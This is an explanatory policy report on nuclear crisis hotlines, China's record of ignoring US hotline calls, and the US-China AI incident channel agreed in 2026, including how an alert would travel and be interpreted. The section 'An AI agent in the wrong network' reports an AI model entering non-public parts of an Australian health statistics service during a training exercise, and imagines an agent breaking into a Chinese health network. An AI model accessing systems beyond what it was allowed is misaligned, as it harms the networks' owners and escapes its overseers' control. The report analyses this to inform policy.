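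### CATALINK

CATALINK is a proposed text hotline for all the nuclear-armed states. There are nine of them, which makes 36 possible pairs, and many pairs have no direct line between leaders or militaries. No existing hotline connects more than two of them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*. The institute is developing the system as an addition to existing lines, and describes three main parts in *The CATALINK Brief* (2026):

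- The Puck is a simple, secure device on which a leader or official writes a text message. It should deliver the message within minutes.
- The Broker is the interface that chooses a route for the message.
- The ROCCS is a permanently active mesh network, in which many relays pass messages along by different radio frequencies and other channels. If one relay fails, the message can go another way.

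If a message could travel by three independent routes and each had a 30 per cent chance of failing during a war, at least one would work about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³). The benefit would be smaller if one event, such as a high-altitude nuclear explosion, could disable several routes at once.

The published design does not depend on AI and is meant to earn trust by being simple and open. The prototype code is public, and each government would build its own devices with parts from suppliers it trusts. The developers also plan to prove mathematically that the hardware and software work as intended. Publishing the code also lets an enemy's AI search it for flaws, but a short program with such a proof has fewer flaws to find.

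CATALINK is still in development. Its basic design dates back at least to *Last Chance* (2020), a Nautilus Institute workshop report. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) describes a later workshop on adding mesh and satellite networks. In March 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology announced continued support from the foreign ministries of Switzerland and Germany, neither of which is a nuclear-armed state. The project needs most of the nuclear powers to join, and ideally all of them, but no nuclear-armed government appears to have publicly committed to joining. Even if they all joined, a leader could still refuse to answer a message sent over the system.

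## US-China hotlines and the new channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. In several of their worst crises, China declined to talk. The AI incident channel, which the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026, could fail in the same way unless they settle who answers it and what that person may say.

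### The older lines and their record

| Date | Arrangement | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | Leaders' link | Secure calls between the two presidents |
| 1998 | Military maritime agreement | Regular meetings about safety at sea |
| 2008 | Defense Telephone Link | Calls between senior defence officials |
| 2014–15 | Two memoranda, with further annexes | Notice of major military activities, rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and a procedure for crisis calls |
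| 2026 | Planned memorandum | Crisis communication and crisis prevention between the two militaries |

In May 1999 American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in what Washington called a mistake. President Clinton tried to phone Jiang Zemin, who did not take a call for about a week. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and Chinese officials did not answer the US embassy's first calls. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's Indo-Pacific coordinator, said in 2021 that American hotline calls had rung for hours in an empty room.

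China does sometimes answer US calls. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart because American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared a US attack. Milley assured him that none was coming, and called again after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. These calls are probably the best evidence that talks between the two militaries can calm the countries' fears of each other, although nobody outside Beijing knows how worried its leaders were.

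In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by cancelling talks between regional commanders, annual defence policy talks, and the meetings on safety at sea, but it did not formally close the telephone link. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. That same day, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, but China refused.

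In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts. The two countries' top generals spoke the following month, and their regional commanders spoke in September 2024. At the Washington summit in September 2026, the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's one-page statement gave few details about the memorandum.

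### Why China doesn't answer

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University blames the way China makes decisions. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes her argument that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days or longer. Junior officers have little freedom to act on their own, so a duty officer who answers the phone may have no response to give and could get into trouble for speaking anyway.

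Chinese officials also think crisis lines may encourage the behaviour that causes crises. American ships and aircraft regularly operate close to China, and the United States may take more risks there if it knows that a call can keep a collision from escalating. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, China's then defence minister, Li Shangfu, asked why these incidents all happened near China and not near other countries. His preferred solution was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

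The United States replies that its forces will operate wherever international law allows, with or without a hotline, so refusing to talk only makes an accident more dangerous. Austin said at the same conference that dialogue "is not a reward. It is a necessity."

The seat belt argument can be put in numbers. If a working line cuts the chance that an encounter becomes a crisis by a fraction *r*, the United States would have to multiply its operations by 1/(1 − *r*) to return to the original number of crises. If the line halved the risk, for example, operations would have to double to cancel the benefit. There is little sign that American patrols depend that closely on whether the line works. But China objects to the patrols themselves, even safe ones, and the fear of an accident is one of the few things that might make Washington send fewer. Beijing could therefore see a line as against its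 interests even if it reduced the danger.

Slow decisions can explain a silence of hours or days, but not why the talks that China cancelled in August 2022 stayed cancelled for more than a year, or why it publicly refused Austin's call. China did both deliberately, to punish Washington. Milley's calls differed because he was offering a reassurance that Beijing wanted, whereas Austin was calling about something embarrassing that China had done. A similar difference could matter for AI incidents, because Beijing would have good reason to listen if Washington called to admit that an American system had malfunctioned, but much less reason to answer questions about a Chinese one.

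### From Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were mismatched, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted towards politics and trade. Biden and Xi made their statement about human control of nuclear weapons six months later, but the Geneva talks did not become a regular series.

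MacCarthy and Schonander trace the new talks to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could protect their systems. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included none from China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

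Trump and Xi met in Beijing the following month. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. China confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

American specialists disagreed about how much to ask for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted agreements placing some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo proposed a crisis-management mechanism with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled hacking and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought even this was too ambitious for the next stage. They wanted technical experts to share methods of testing models and reducing risks, without either side making its actions conditional on the other's. But they suggested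 that the two sides might promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened.

Washington's proposal in September fell between these positions. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters on Sunday 20 September, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). There Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. By Monday Bessent was telling CNBC that the two sides had agreed on an "incident line", according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* ["US Treasury secretary: China and the US will continue discussing AI in Shenzhen"]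 (2026).

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman who described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The earlier Geneva talks took place outside that mechanism, so the AI talks had moved from diplomats to officials whose main business was tariffs. This probably helped the two sides reach an agreement, because Bessent and He were already meeting regularly and had their leaders' confidence. It may help less in an emergency, when specialists in computer security or military command will need to talk.

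### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published separate texts on AI rather than a joint one, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
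| Their status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump uses "super intelligence" (SI) as his preferred name for AI in general, not in its usual sense of a system far better than people at almost everything. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but Beijing kept writing "AI". The difference matters only if the two terms have different meanings. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes the American term as covering "emerging technologies", which might suggest a narrower range. A fault in ten-year-old software that sorts radar signals would be an AI incident in the ordinary sense, but an American official could reasonably doubt that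 it was an SI incident and, with no written rule, may decide not to send anything.

The two governments also tie the agreement to different policies on AI governance. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that three days after the visit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said Beijing still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A bilateral channel is compatible with both positions, which may be one reason the governments agreed to it.

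### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026, also on ChinaTechNews.com), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. A week later, neither government had announced a separate date for the exchange.

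Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carries China's official account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The account doesn't mention the incident channel or a meeting of specialists. It mentions plans for an "action plan" to build a relationship of "strategic stability", but China uses that phrase to mean steady relations in general, including trade, rather than the absence of an incentive to strike first.

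There is no public report of a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised. The only announced result was the understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. On 20 November, Bessent described it as one of the trip's major achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government announced the channel's opening or any rules for using it.

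According to the September texts, the next exchange was due in November, but neither side has publicly explained what happened to it. A missed or very modest meeting would not prove that the dialogue has failed, since the first US-Soviet hotline also needed technical work after the leaders had agreed on it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies.

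### What the channel still lacks

In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments would have to report, or what either government should do after receiving an alert. Berkowitz (2026) had noted in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear what would trigger a notification and what it would contain. Christopher LaRoche, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed to crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model. According to EconoTimes, he argued that one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack unless both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

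Staffing the channel is hard because the two governments divide responsibility for AI differently. In China, the responsibilities of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department include AI, although the Commerce Ministry's trade mechanism has hosted the recent talks. In the United States, AsiaOne reports, responsibility is spread across the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and the Treasury negotiated the channel. An alert sent from one finance official to another would have to pass through several other officials before it reached anyone who could stop a military response.

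The State Department's National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which already handles messages about cyber incidents, would be an obvious choice to run the American end, but neither government has said that the channel will go through it. China would also need a counterpart office, authorized to acknowledge messages before the leadership has decided on a position. Even a reply of "received, we are checking" would be better than no answer.

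The threshold for reporting an AI incident could depend on causes or on effects. A rule based on causes, such as reporting every case in which an AI system disobeyed its instructions, would produce many trivial alerts and require an investigation before each one. A rule based on effects would be easier to follow. For example, each side could promise to report whenever an AI system developed in its territory entered the other government's computers without permission, whatever the reason. That rule would miss dangerous failures that had not yet crossed a border, but officials could apply it within hours.

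The governments would also have to exempt espionage, openly or by unspoken agreement, because each spies on the other's networks and neither will report its own operations. Officials would routinely break a rule that required such reports, and it would soon mean nothing. The channel would therefore probably have to cover only intrusions that no government ordered.

### An AI agent in the wrong network

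OpenAI has described an incident that shows how such an intrusion could happen. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

Suppose the same thing happened in China. An American company is training an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions on a computer without a person directing each one. While looking for statistics, the agent gets into a Chinese government health network. The table shows how the warning would get from the company to Beijing.

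| Step | What would have to happen | What the governments have left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | The company notices where its agent has been | Whether it must tell Washington, and how quickly |
| Assessment | US officials decide whether this is a reportable incident | The threshold, and whether a civilian network counts |
| Clearance | Someone approves an alert | Who has the authority |
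| Transmission | The alert reaches an office in Beijing | Which office, in what format and language |
| Distribution | That office tells the network's owners and the military | Whether it has to, and how fast |
| Response | China checks the account and decides what to do | Whether it should pause countermeasures or may ask for evidence |

The first step differs most from missile notices. The US Air Force knows the date of its own tests, but Washington may know nothing about a company's experiment until the company calls. An official who receives a Chinese complaint before then might deny any American involvement in good faith and later have to retract the denial, which would make the next message less believable. In 1995, Norway's warning about its research rocket got lost at the fifth step.

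Australia, a US ally, was unlikely to treat the Medicare intrusion as an attack. Chinese officials would have more reason for suspicion, since American agencies do spy on Chinese networks and could use a company's experiment as cover. Much would therefore depend on whether the warning arrived before China noticed the intrusion. A state that had attacked on purpose might well claim afterwards that it was an accident, but it would rarely report an intrusion that the victim hadn't yet noticed.

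Suppose Beijing initially thinks the intrusion is equally likely to have been deliberate or accidental. The next table uses invented rates to show how a message, or the lack of one, should change that estimate.

| Situation | Chance of a message after an accident | Chance of a message after a deliberate intrusion | Chance it was deliberate, if a message comes | Chance it was deliberate, if none comes |
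| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message before the victim has noticed | 40% | 5% | 11% | 61% |
| Message after the victim complains | 80% | 40% | 33% | 75% |
| Message within a day from a government known to be slow | 10% | 5% | 33% | 51% |

In the top row, for instance, once a message arrives, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11 per cent. Confessing promptly is far more convincing than denying intent after the other side complains.

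The last column shows that the channel can make silence more alarming. Without a channel, silence is weak evidence of a government's intentions. Once a government has promised to report accidents, its silence after a complaint raises the estimated probability of a deliberate attack from 50 to 75 per cent, even though the real reason may be that a company was late or a lawyer was unsure about the threshold. If everyone knows that a government takes days to answer, as Freeman describes, its silence hardly changes the estimate. But then the channel is of almost no use on the first day, when an automated cyber exchange would do most of its damage.

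The case is harder when the model is Chinese and the target is American. Almost all of China's models are open-source, so anyone can download one, alter it and run it on a private computer. Bessent wants each government to notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, but Beijing might never learn that somebody in a third country had used a modified Chinese model to break into an American agency. Making each government responsible for the companies and computers on its territory would avoid this problem, but then the channel would not cover such attacks.

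### What Sisson and Jiang propose

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published detailed proposals for situations like this a couple of weeks before the Washington summit. Both belong to a US-China dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne reports that the dialogue's work helps inform official discussions, although neither government has endorsed these proposals.

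Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim would struggle to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

Jiang would forbid AI to decide on the use of nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems on its own, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. The hypothetical intrusion into a Chinese health network would involve a protected target under these rules. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for very different degrees of automation. He proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, so that one side could tell the other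 that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

That last option is useful because it lets an official call before the facts are clear. A message such as "this may be ours, we are investigating and have shut the system down" gives the other side a reason to wait. The victim can also partly check the claim, since it should see the activity stop.

The September agreement only partly resembles Jiang's hotline. The governments have not described their channel as military and have published no red lines to go with it. Jiang's hotline would also have the problems of the existing lines. For example, a colonel answering a dedicated AI telephone would still need permission to speak. A standing rule to acknowledge every alert immediately would improve the channel more than better equipment would, and the planned military memorandum could include one.

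A ban on attacking nuclear command systems would be easy to state but almost impossible to verify in advance. It could still help the two sides interpret an intrusion after it happened. If each believed the other usually kept to the ban, it would have more reason to think that an intrusion into its missile warning network was an accident or the work of a third party.

### Rivalry as an obstacle and a cause

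If the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, as Lonergan argues, they need to make it less likely that one side misreads an accident, but they don't need to slow the AI race. Lonergan also notes that China worries that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule as well as international security. Beijing might therefore regard a foreign chatbot that spreads banned political material as a serious incident, while Washington surely would not.

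Chip controls are the most visible obstacle. The Commerce Department tightened them again on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Analysts saw the new curbs as one of several tests of the détente, according to *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026). George Chen, a consultant interviewed for *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thought farm trade was a much easier subject for the two leaders than AI and chips. The meeting still went ahead, with AI safety on the agenda.

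MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. McGuire, who favours tighter controls, agrees that tightening them need not prevent cooperation on safety. The separation has held so far, and Washington kept chips out of its September proposal. But it will last only as long as China accepts it, and in 2024 Beijing called off the nuclear talks over a separate dispute about arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese officials also argue that safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and they could make the same complaint about a request for details of a Chinese model's failures.

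The two countries also quarrel over distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Next Web reported in September that US security agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". An American company that suspects Chinese rivals of copying its models will be reluctant to let Washington tell Beijing how one of those models escaped from a test. An alert can reveal that a system is unusually capable, that its developer's security is poor, or that a particular foreign network is vulnerable. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

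This may be enough for a first alert. The receiver needs to know which network the system entered, when it did so and whether it has stopped, but not how the model works. The victim could find some of the most useful facts in its own records, so sending them reveals little.

Rivalry also helped to create the channel. Anthropic built Mythos in competition with other companies, and its hacking ability alarmed both governments. American restrictions then kept the most capable version from China, so Beijing had few ways besides diplomacy to learn about a danger it couldn't test. Washington blames Chinese models for cyberattacks. Bessent has called continued American leadership the best defence against them, and evidently sees no conflict between staying ahead and setting up a warning system. Trump is more hesitant. He agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails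 that might make the United States lose its lead, and in Shenzhen he opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The four tests give different results for the old lines and the new one.

| Claim | Did AI competition come first? | Did officials name AI? | Can the steps be traced? | Did the same thing happen without AI? |
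| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI race made China refuse military contact in 2022–23 | Partly, but the August 2022 break came before the chip controls | No, they named Taiwan and the balloon | No | Yes, in 1999 and 2001 |
| The AI race led to the incident channel | Yes | Yes | Largely, from Mythos through the May summit to the September proposal | Earlier hotlines also followed a fright, such as the Cuban missile crisis |
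| The channel has made a crisis less dangerous | Yes | Bessent says the dialogue is meant to prevent misunderstanding | No, since there is no public record of an alert | Milley's calls may have done so in 2020–21 |

The middle claim describes one of the best-supported effects of the AI race on relations between nuclear powers, and a helpful one. The claim is weakest on motive. Trump and Xi also wanted to preserve a trade truce and have agreements to announce, so without Mythos they might have found another subject, but they would have had little reason to choose a warning system for AI.
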